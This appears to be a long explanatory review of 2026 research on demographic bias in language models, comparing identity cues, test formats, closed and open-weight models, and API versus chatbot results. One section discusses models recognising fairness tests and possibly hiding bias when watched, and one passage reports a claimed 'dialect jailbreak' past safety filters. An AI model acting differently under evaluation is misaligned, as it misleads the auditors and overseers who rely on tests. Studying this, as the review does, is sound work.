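The dialect figure probably overstates how much dialect differs from the other cues. Each question had only one dialect version, whereas each list supplied 100 names per race, so the dialect shifts contain much more random variation, which lowers their correlation with the other shifts. Correlations throughout the table are also raised because every shift is a cued answer minus the same no-cue answer, so a chance fluctuation in the no-cue answer moves all the shifts together.

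*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between six cues in seven models, including GPT-4o mini. These high correlations are compatible with the findings above, because the study correlated the answers themselves and not the shifts. A question about chest pain gets a "Yes" under almost any cue, which makes the correlation high even if the cues have unrelated effects. The cues did lead to different conclusions about group differences. Across 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race, a name in the system prompt produced significant group differences in 1, a real earlier conversation in 9, and a statement by the user in 20.

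### When the direction reverses

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. A ratio above 1 means Black users more often got a "Yes" to a medical or legal question, or a higher salary figure. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios that different cues produced.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
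| Health | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1.001 to 1.075 |
| Law | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.063 |
| Salary | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

The researchers counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and the ratios' 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. Eight of the nine pairs of task and model had at least one reversal, all except OLMo on health. Gender also produced reversals in eight of the nine pairs.

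Some of these reversals are too small to matter. GPT-5.2's lowest salary ratio, 0.999, means a difference of only $100 on a salary of $100,000. The reversal in its legal answers is larger. One cue made favourable answers about 4 percent less common for Black users than for white users, and another made them about 2 percent more common.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked how often an auditor with only one cue would reach the wrong conclusion. They used the majority direction among the cues as the reference. For race, 32.4 percent of single-cue results (23 of 71) disagreed with it, and for gender, 22.6 percent did. GPT-5.2's disagreement rate for race was above average, at 11 of 23 results.

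The majority is an unreliable reference. In two of the nine pairs, five of the eight cue results disagreed with the supposed majority. If each of the eight cues were equally likely to point up or down, about 36 percent would disagree with the majority on average. The comparison is rough, since the three lists of names tend to agree with one another, but it suggests that these models may have no consistent racial bias on these questions. An audit with a single cue could still report one. Dialect disagreed with the majority most often, in six of the nine pairs, and names rarely did.

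### What a cue signals, and what else it carries

One reason for the inconsistency is that a cue may not signal the group to the model at all. Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the same prompts again and asked it to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3 percent of the prompts that explicitly labeled the user as Black, but for 9.7 percent of those in dialect and 0.2 percent of those with an earlier conversation. For names, the share was 35.6 percent with a list that included Jamarcus and Lakendra, and 8.6 percent with one that included Andre and Naomi. If an audit based on conversations finds no racial difference, the model may not have connected the conversations with race.

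However, a model can respond to a cue without linking it to an identity. OLMo never classified a dialect prompt as coming from a Black user, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. OLMo may have been responding to the grammar.

Cues also change other features of the prompt, such as its reading level. Questions without a cue averaged about a US sixth-grade reading level, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. Adding an earlier conversation raised this by four and a half to five grades, and using dialect lowered it by two thirds of a grade. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine pairs of task and model. The race that the model inferred generally predicted the answers better than the race the researchers had intended to signal.

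There is little evidence that inferred race affects GPT-5.2's answers. The model recommended about $1,240 more when it classified the user as Black than when it classified the user as white, but its medical and legal answers showed no such effect. None of the three estimates was statistically significant in a further analysis that also controlled for length, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness.

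Names suggest social class as well as race, and job applications contain many other hints. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these hints by using male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, so a man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". Five older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated salaries 1 to 2.8 percent higher on average for the male versions.

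The researchers then varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four models in two recruiter roles. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An auditor who wants to know how a model responds to a woman's name should therefore keep the wording the same. But people describe women and men differently in reference letters, so the combined gap may be closer to what real applicants experience.

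Some identity cues are also job qualifications. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 closed and open-weight models on résumés for jobs in Singapore that had no names but listed languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. They inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity with the languages included and 0.13 without them. The study left out jobs that require a particular language, but an employer in Singapore might still value Mandarin, so some of the preference may be for the language skill.

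### Sounding like a group or stating it

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared dialect with stated identity. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user stated an identity, such as a Black man who works as a sales executive. In others the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English. The sentence opening was always in standard English.

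Qwen never refused. Gemma refused users 7.5 percentage points more often when they said they were Black than when they said they were white, and it rarely refused anyone who wrote in dialect. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers safety filters and that dialect bypasses them, which they call a "dialect jailbreak".

Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation, since only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

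| How the user signalled identity | Evasions by Gemma |
|---|---|
| Said they were Black | 630 |
| Said they were white or Singaporean (two versions together) | 848 |
| Wrote in African American Vernacular English | 116 |
| Wrote in Singlish | 16 |
| Wrote in standard English and stated nothing | 95 |

Users who wrote in African American Vernacular English got slightly more evasions than users who wrote in standard English and said nothing about themselves. Evasions became common when the prompt included a biography, whatever race it mentioned, and were most common when it said the user was Black. Most of the dialect's apparent benefit therefore comes from leaving out the biography. Singlish may have had a benefit beyond that. The result still matters for chatbots that store facts about their users, but it comes from one small open-weight model.

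### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The task can change a result even when the cue stays the same. Lukk wrote 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, modelled them on real crowdfunding campaigns, and used names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models, eleven of them closed, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among the claimants.

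In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind white ones, or about one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, which could be chance, and Black claimants did no worse than white ones. So only Asian claimants clearly did better than white ones in the ratings but worse in the rankings, and all these differences are small. The cause of the hardship mattered far more. When dividing the money, the models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had brought it on themselves, for example by quitting a job.

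Lukk also compared obvious tests with disguised ones. In an obvious test, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In a disguised test, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the names across stories so that racial differences would show up over many prompts. The average gap between white claimants and other groups was $36 in the obvious tests and $121 in the disguised ones. Lukk concludes that tests with identical appeals understate the differences models produce in more realistic settings.

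The conclusion may be right, but chance could account for part of the increase. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation counts as a difference. Disguised tests have more of this variation because the stories differ. The study also had no placebo condition, in which all the names come from the same group, to show how large a gap would appear without any difference in race.

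### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for Lukk's reversal in job applications, credit files and emergency patients. They sent 40,726 requests to three closed models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight ones (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5), using twelve profiles in each field and 40 names. The models rated one profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on one profile, or ranked four, with ties allowed.

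The researchers planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian people with white people, and women with men, in three fields and three formats. None of the differences was significant after correction. In the main test, which examined whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings, the difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

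That interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests. Vohra and Ravikiran based their margins on Lukk's results, using 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, they could rule out a rating advantage for Black applicants above 0.084 points and a ranking penalty above 0.052 positions. They disclose that their initial ranking sample was too small to support the ranking conclusion and that they enlarged it after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk found.

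Black applicants may still have a slight advantage in ratings. The estimated advantage was 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. Neither estimate was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though both would have been without it. When the researchers switched on reasoning in two of the models, the hiring advantage in those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

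Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check what their analysis could detect. The analysis estimated planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 at 0.48 and 0.19, respectively. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, and could not distinguish either from zero. The analysis could therefore detect a large bias, but the effects in dispute are closer in size to the disparities it missed.

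They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The estimates went in the same directions as Lukk's, but both could have been due to chance. The reversal may come from something about charitable appeals, or it may arise because Lukk's models had to put the appeals in order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

### Order and composition

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049, although we can't be certain from the data that order mattered more. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial model whose ability to pick the right résumé from a list varied with where the résumé appeared.

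An audit that always listed the white applicant first would create a racial gap larger than the one Lukk found for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by placing each race in every position equally often. With only two candidates, an auditor can run each comparison in both orders, as Tan and colleagues did.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported another kind of false bias because their schedule for testing a reworded rating instruction happened to assign Black names to weaker applications. With the new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names averaged 3.43. The same two sets had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. The effect of the rewording disappeared once the researchers compared the same applications.

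### Do models recognise a fairness test?

A model might behave better than usual if it detects that it is taking a fairness test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) offers some early evidence, finding that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender. However, some of those prompts mentioned gender explicitly, which could change a model's choice of pronouns even if it did not detect a test.

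Concern about models recognizing tests extends beyond fairness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

Vohra and Ravikiran measured recognition by showing each model its earlier request in a new conversation and asking what the request was for. In one version the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and in another it answered in its own words. The table compares the answers with how often the models had ranked all four applicants equally.

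| The four applications | Ranked equally | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, with names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, with names from one group (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The ties in the first row are weak evidence that the models noticed the test and hid a racial preference, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in something like a hobby (second row), where they had no racial preference to hide. Four identical applications deserve equal ranks in any case. But the comparison can't rule out concealment, because the models described the hobby version as a fairness test just as often, so the identical applications always came with a recognisable test.

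The placebo shows that the list itself prompted many of the answers. Models chose "fairness test" for 74 percent of bundles that contained no racial comparison, slightly more often than for the disguised bundles that contained one. Even for a single application, the share ranged from 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked the open question, the models never described a single application as a fairness test. An auditor who used only the list would greatly overestimate recognition. The open question may underestimate it, since a model doesn't necessarily mention everything that affects its answer.

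The disguised rankings and single ratings give better evidence on whether models conceal bias by behaving fairly only when they recognise a test. If they did, these formats should have revealed a bias against minorities. In hiring, the disguised rankings showed no penalty above 0.052 positions for Black applicants, and the single ratings slightly favoured them. Concealment therefore probably doesn't explain the small differences in this study, at least for hiring decisions where a name is the only cue.

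### Designing a test that separates these effects

An auditor testing a closed model that screens rental applicants should choose cues that the landlord's software would receive, such as a name or an email written in dialect. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting the result for each one as well as the range, because a pooled average would hide cases where two cues produce differences in opposite directions.

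Before the main test, the auditor can ask the model in separate conversations to guess the applicant's race from each cue. If it almost never guesses "Black", a finding of no difference is weak evidence of how it treats applicants whose race it recognises. An email in African American Vernacular English also needs a control, such as an equally informal email in another dialect.

The audit should test the model's scores if the landlord uses it to score applicants one at a time, and its rankings if the landlord uses it to pick from a shortlist. For rankings, the applications should differ in quality, because identical ones can lead to ties. Every group should appear equally often with each application and in each position, including in any subset that the auditor analyses separately. Placebo shortlists, in which all the names come from one group, show how large a gap the design produces by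 chance.

The equivalence margin should reflect what matters to applicants, not the results of an earlier study. If the margin is two percentage points, the auditor can change enough recorded decisions to create a gap of that size and run the analysis on the altered data. If the analysis does not detect the gap, the audit needs more applications before it can support a claim of equal treatment.

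## Do closed and open-weight models differ when they take the same test?

Open-weight models are cheaper to study than closed ones and easier to examine in detail, so it would help researchers if findings about one kind applied to the other. Several 2026 studies gave both kinds the same prompts. In about half of these studies, identity cues affected the closed models less on average, but the two groups' results usually overlapped. In a test of replies to people in distress, one closed model and one open-weight model had the two worst results. The closed models also tended to be newer and to come from different developers, which may matter more than whether the weights are public.

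### Political questions

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight and three closed models about ten contested subjects, including abortion, immigration and the war in Ukraine. The closed models were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers' registered plan covered only open-weight models, and they added the closed ones later.

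One part of the test changed the politically loaded words in a question. In one version, a model had to say whether Britain should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other version used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation" instead. Such words are an implicit cue to the user's politics, but they also contain claims, such as that the invasion was unprovoked. The models either chose a point on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which three judge models scored on the same scale.

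| Effect of changing the wording | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, multiple choice | 1.10 points (0.51 to 1.55) | 0.51 points (0.16 to 1.01) |
| Average shift, free text | 0.66 points (0.27 to 0.92) | 0.31 points (0.25 to 0.36) |
| Pairs that changed sides, multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Pairs that changed sides, free text | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Pairs that changed sides, both formats | 16.9% | 4.2% |

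The closed models' average of 4.2 percent describes none of them well. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, or about 24 of 115, while the other two did so in at most 0.9 percent, or about one pair. Luna's rate is close to the open-weight average. When the researchers sent each of these prompts five times unchanged, Luna gave answers on both sides for only 4.3 percent of them, so random variation can't explain much of its rate.

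The free-text results are less certain for the closed models. Any two judges agreed on whether a reply was for, against or neutral 70 to 78 percent of the time for open-weight models, but only 40 to 58 percent of the time for closed ones. People checked the judges' scores only on replies from open-weight models. With Llama 4 Scout as the only judge, 20.5 percent of pairs changed sides for open-weight models and 11.3 percent for closed ones. With Command A, the shares were 7.8 and 0.6 percent. The closed models had lower rates under every judge, but the rates depend heavily on the judge.

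In a second part of the test, the questions contained an assumption, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that immigration lowers wages. The average effect was 1.22 points for open-weight models and 0.94 for closed ones, though the two groups overlapped considerably. In free text, Gemini's shift of 1.79 points was larger than those of four open-weight models. These results are weaker evidence about identity, because a model asked how immigration lowers wages may just be answering the question.

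The third part kept the same question but put a description of the user before it, such as a liberal Black man in his 40s with a secondary education. The 2,700 descriptions varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. All eight models in the analysis shifted their answers towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points in the six open-weight models, and was 0.61 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna.

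The other four details had little effect. Ideology accounted for 10 to 37 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for everything else in the analysis, while no other detail accounted for more than 1.9 percent. The clearest small effect was that models gave non-binary users slightly more liberal answers than they gave men. The difference was 0.16 to 0.28 points in the open-weight models, 0.17 in Luna and 0.03 in Haiku.

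### Refusals as missing data

An audit can compare only the answers it gets. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 17.9 percent of the prompts that included a user description, including 72 percent of those about abortion. It refused conservatives more often (25.5 percent) than liberals (16.2 percent) or politically neutral users (11.9 percent). If its answers to liberals and conservatives would have differed more on the refused questions than on the others, the remaining answers understate the gap.

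Unequal refusal rates are themselves a difference in treatment, and they occur in open-weight models too. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5 percent of prompts from conservatives and 3.1 percent of those from liberals. A refusal may bother a conservative user more than an answer half a point to the left.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues sent each refused prompt up to five more times, after which they had usable answers from Haiku to 88 percent of prompts. Few users would ask the same question six times, so the data describe what Haiku says when it does answer. The researchers then compared pairs of prompts that asked the same question and differed only in whether the user was liberal or conservative, keeping the pairs in which Haiku answered both. This left 79 percent of the pairs and reduced Haiku's gap from 0.62 to 0.58 points.

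Matching can't reveal what the missing answers would have been, but it is possible to calculate how much they could matter. On a five-point scale, the gap within any pair lies between −4 and 4. If a share m of the pairs is incomplete and the others have an average gap of d_obs, the true average gap d satisfies

$$(1-m)\,d_{\text{obs}} - 4m \;\le\; d \;\le\; (1-m)\,d_{\text{obs}} + 4m$$

For Haiku, m is 0.21 and d_obs is 0.58, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.3. The published range is narrower, from −0.045 to 1.146, as expected if many incomplete pairs lack only one of their two answers. Because this range still includes zero, the data alone can't guarantee that Haiku favours the user's side. However, a gap of zero or less would require an extreme pattern of missing answers, and counting every missing answer as neutral gives a gap of 0.55. For GPT-6 Luna, which eventually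 answered nearly everything, the range is only 0.676 to 0.682.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the prompts with a user description, even after the retries. For most of the rest, it wrote an overview of the issue without choosing a rating, and it did this more often when the user was described as conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore left it out of this part of the analysis.

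Excluding Gemini was reasonable, but it affects the comparison. Without Gemini, both remaining closed models show a smaller ideology effect than every open-weight model. Gemini's usable answers had a gap of 1.06 points, or 0.90 after matching, both larger than Command A's 0.83, so the two groups overlap when Gemini is included.

### Replies to people in distress

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how models reply to social media posts by people in distress, most of whom expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. The researchers added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", before each post and left the rest unchanged. They used nine marginalised and four majority identities, and excluded posts that already mentioned such an identity.

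The stated identity barely changed the models' safety behaviour. Within each model, the rates of recognising a suicide risk and of giving a crisis contact differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The models differed far more from each other, with Phi-4-mini recognising the risk about half the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash at least 96 percent of the time.

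Some models explained the person's distress differently depending on the person's stated identity. In reply to a post that mentioned worries about rent, one model referred to "financial worries" when the writer was White but to "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant. The table shows how often each model attributed the distress to the stated identity in replies to 654 posts that expressed suicidal thoughts.

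| Model | Kind | Blamed a marginalised identity | Blamed a majority identity | Blamed a marginalised identity, with clinician-written instructions | Refused (marginalised identities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open-weight | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Open-weight | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
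| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | Open-weight | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 16.5% |

Gemini and Qwen also stood out on a second collection of 500 posts about self-harm. Gemini blamed marginalised identities in 8.7 percent of replies and majority ones in 0.3 percent, while Qwen did so in 8.9 and 0.2 percent. Immigrants fared worst, with Gemini linking their distress to being an immigrant in 14 percent of replies in the first collection and 34 percent in the second, compared with 11 and 20 percent for Qwen.

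A judge model made these classifications. One of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 49. In the first collection, the judge flagged 1.7 percent of Gemini's replies to posts that stated no identity. Gemini's 1.1 percent rate for Muslims is therefore no evidence of a problem, but its rate for immigrants is far above 1.7 percent.

The researchers also gave the models instructions, written with a clinician, to sort each post into one of three levels of concern and follow set steps, such as giving a crisis line number and asking whether the person was safe. With these instructions, the models gave crisis contacts in 93 to 100 percent of replies. Across all six models, the rate of blaming marginalised identities fell from 1.9 to 0.3 percent in the first collection and from 3.6 to 0.8 percent in the second.

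The instructions don't mention identity. They probably worked by leaving the model less room to interpret, since for the most serious posts they asked for fewer than about 150 words and ruled out general advice. They also reduced other references to identity, some of which may have been helpful.

Refusals also complicate this comparison. Goel and colleagues counted generic reassurance as a refusal, and by that definition Phi-4-mini and Llama refused far more often than the other models. A model that gives little detail about someone's situation has few chances to explain it wrongly. But GPT-4o mini and MedGemma rarely refused and also seldom blamed identity, so refusals explain at most part of the difference between models.

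### Are closed models less affected?

The strongest evidence that they are comes from Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*. Their test describes two people and asks a question that the text doesn't answer, so the correct reply is "Unknown". For example, it asks which of two people in a park has trouble remembering things. One version states that one of them is old, while another says only that one has wrinkles and the other smooth skin. The bias score is

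$$S = (1-A)(2s-1)$$

where A is the share of "Unknown" replies and s is the share of the other replies that fit the stereotype. A model that always says "Unknown" scores 0, as does one that guesses evenly. A model that always picks the stereotype scores 1.

| Model | Kind | "Unknown", group stated | "Unknown", group hinted at | Bias score, group hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 97% | 76% | 0.03 |
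| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 89% | 42% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 98% | 68% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open-weight | 87% | 30% | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Open-weight | 86% | 31% | 0.34 |
| Six others | Open-weight | 75% to 98% | 17% to 40% | 0.23 to 0.39 |

Every closed model had a lower bias score than every open-weight one. When the question didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-5 mini didn't guess much less often than GPT-OSS-120B (58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent). But its guesses fitted the stereotype less often, at about 58 percent compared with about 74 percent.

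Vedula and colleagues gave the closed models only 600 items to save money, while the open-weight models got about 8,000 in each condition. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap. Even if only 150 of the 600 items were unanswerable questions with hints, GPT-5 mini's score would have a margin of error of about 0.12, which is half the difference between its score and the GPT-OSS scores.

Results for pay advice in India are more mixed. Nair and colleagues found average gaps of 13.5 percent (Kimi K2.5) to 37.9 percent (Sarvam 105B, an Indian model) in four open-weight models, and 8.1 to 28.5 percent in the closed ones. The gap was larger on average in the open-weight models, but the closed GPT-5.4 mini had a larger gap than the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

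The two models with the largest gaps, Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2, were also the least consistent about which groups got the highest and lowest figures. Random variation would produce this pattern, so these models may be noisier rather than more biased. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the groups more consistently, and small, regular losses for a group usually near the bottom could add up to more than large, erratic ones.

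Several other results favour closed models only weakly. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 was the least biased of six models and treated only one of 14 groups, working-class students, significantly differently. In the pain-treatment audit, only open-weight models had differences that survived any correction, but 14 of the 17 models were open-weight. The five-model hiring test found no significant differences in either closed or open-weight models.

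*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* reports that adding race and gender to a decision moved GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 logits (units of log odds) and the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B's by 1.34. This may not mean that GPT-4.1 changed more decisions, because a large shift in logits can barely change a very confident model's probability of giving an answer. A fall from 99.9 to 99 percent is a shift of 2.3 logits, while a rise from 50 to 79 percent is only 1.3.

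Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave two models programming problems along with descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience. The closed Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.54 percentage points fewer problems on average with a description than without one. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B changed more, improving by 3.4 to 5.7 percent with each of the 18 descriptions. Because every description helped, the improvement more likely came from the extra text than from the user's identity.

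A claim about closed models in general also rests on very few cases, because each model counts as one case however many replies it gives. In the political test, the three closed models had the smallest, third-smallest and fourth-smallest shifts in free text. Three models picked at random from the ten would rank at least that low one time in 30, which is suggestive, but these models were not picked at random.

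### What else differs between the two kinds

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers, so if closed and open-weight models behave differently, the cause must be something that tends to accompany the decision to publish.

Age is one possible explanation for the difference. The three closed models in the political test date from March to October 2026, while five of the seven open-weight models date from 2024 or 2025. But in multiple choice, loaded words shifted the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash the most among the open-weight models and those of Qwen 3.6 27B the least, though both date from 2026.

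Newer models aren't always less affected. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, two generations of Google's open-weight model, at the same number of parameters. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives grew from 1.11 points in Gemma 2 to 1.47 in Gemma 3. That 0.36-point increase is more than half the difference between the open-weight and closed averages. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), a study of stereotypes in characters that models invent, found that GPT-4o was among the least biased models and GPT-5 among the most.

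Size is harder to assess because developers of closed models rarely disclose it. The open-weight models in the distress study have only about 4 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 was also compared with two small open-weight models, so neither comparison can separate the effect of size from that of being closed or open-weight. Among the open-weight models in *ImplicitBBQ*, though, larger models weren't less biased. Mistral 7B had the lowest bias score and Llama 3.3 70B the highest, while the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same although one is six times the size of the other.

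Each developer also trains its models differently. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are both closed and came out within weeks of each other, yet loaded words shifted Luna's multiple-choice answers almost three times as far as Haiku's. There is no general ranking of models from most to least suggestible, either. Loaded words shifted Qwen 3.6 27B's answers less than those of any other open-weight model, but stated ideology shifted them more than those of any other model.

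Refusal policies and hosting can create differences that have little to do with what a model has learned. When the provider's filter blocked a reply from Gemini, Goel and colleagues counted it as a refusal by the model. A downloaded model has no such filter unless someone adds one. Goel and colleagues also ran the open-weight models compressed to four bits per weight. Compression may have contributed to the large gap between the two copies of Gemma 3 12B in the pain-treatment audit, so researchers who compress only the open-weight models can mistake an effect of compression for an effect of openness.

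### A comparison that would isolate openness

A fairer test would compare models of similar age from the same developer. OpenAI released the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and the closed GPT-5 mini within days of each other in August 2025, and their bias scores in *ImplicitBBQ* were 0.33 and 0.09. The developer and release date can't explain that difference, but it might come from training or from model size, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed for GPT-5 mini.

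One pair can't separate openness from the peculiarities of two models, so the test needs several. Google's Gemma and Gemini could form another pair. For each developer k, the auditor would measure the same signed difference between groups, B, in both models and average the contrast over K developers:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\left|B_k^{\text{open}}\right| - \left|B_k^{\text{closed}}\right|\right)$$

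The absolute values matter because a model that favours women by two points is as far from equal treatment as one that favours men by two. Taking absolute values also makes random variation look like bias, so each model needs enough replies to make its own error small. If openness made no difference, three pairs would still all differ in the same direction a quarter of the time, and six pairs would do so about 3 percent of the time.

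The auditor should give both models in a pair every item, with the same amount of reasoning and the same temperature, which has to be 1 for some closed models. The open-weight model should run uncompressed. The auditor should count refusals as results, record replies blocked by a provider's filter separately, and report how much the missing answers could change the comparison.

The auditor can measure the effect of hosting without a closed model by sending the same prompts to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model and to the developer's paid service for that model. Any difference beyond the noise floor must come from how the developer runs the model, such as with added filters, hidden instructions or lower numerical precision.

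Six good pairs would show whether results from Gemma predict results from Gemini well enough to make testing Gemini unnecessary. For an auditor with a small budget, that is more useful than knowing whether openness causes differences in the results. Even six pairs would not prove that it does, because a developer may train a model differently when it plans to release the weights.

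## Do API tests show what users of chatbot products receive?

Most of the tests described so far sent questions to closed models through an API, but someone like Tyrone would probably ask about his weight loss on a website or in an app. The provider then adds text to his question before the model receives it, and may change the reply before he sees it. Researchers who sent identical questions both ways often got different results, and on one test a model's score differed by 28 percentage points. They did not vary the user's identity, though, so we can't tell from their results whether gaps between groups are larger or smaller in the products than in API tests.

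### The layers of a chat product

A chat product can create a difference between users' responses that the model alone would not produce. It can also remove a difference or hide it from an auditor. The examples in the table are invented.

| Layer | How it could add a difference | How it could remove or hide one |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to match the user's tone leads to simpler answers for someone who writes in dialect | An instruction to ignore gender in pay advice evens out the figures |
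| Memory | A religion mentioned last month accompanies today's question about salary | A stored medical history leaves the model less to guess from a name |
| Routing (choosing which model answers) | Certain words send a question to a weaker model, and some groups use those words more | All medical questions go to a model with smaller gaps |
| Tools | A search in Spanish finds worse pages than the same search in English | An official database gives every voter the same deadline |
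| Filters | A filter reacts to the word "Muslim" and blocks a harmless question | A filter replaces an insulting reply with a refusal, so the auditor never sees the insult |

Real products have shown similar effects. Google's AI Overviews gave different answers about white and Black doctors, which Google attributed to web pages. OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, note that nothing indicates API requests to GPT-4o are switched between models in this way.

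An auditor can imitate some layers through an API, for instance by writing the user's details into the prompt, but where the details go may affect the result. In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues found that a model's bias can differ between system prompts and user prompts. A product might put a remembered fact in the system prompt, while an auditor who begins a question with "I'm a Muslim" puts it in the user's message. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* can't show how much position matters, because it put names in the system prompt and stated identities in the user's message, so the position and the kind of cue changed together.

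### Identical questions sent by both routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of API and chatbot responses in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy. Their software ran each question five times, each time submitting the same prompt to a new chat on the website and to the API within seconds of each other. They switched off memory for all tests. They also switched off web search, except with Gemini, where they asked the model not to use it.

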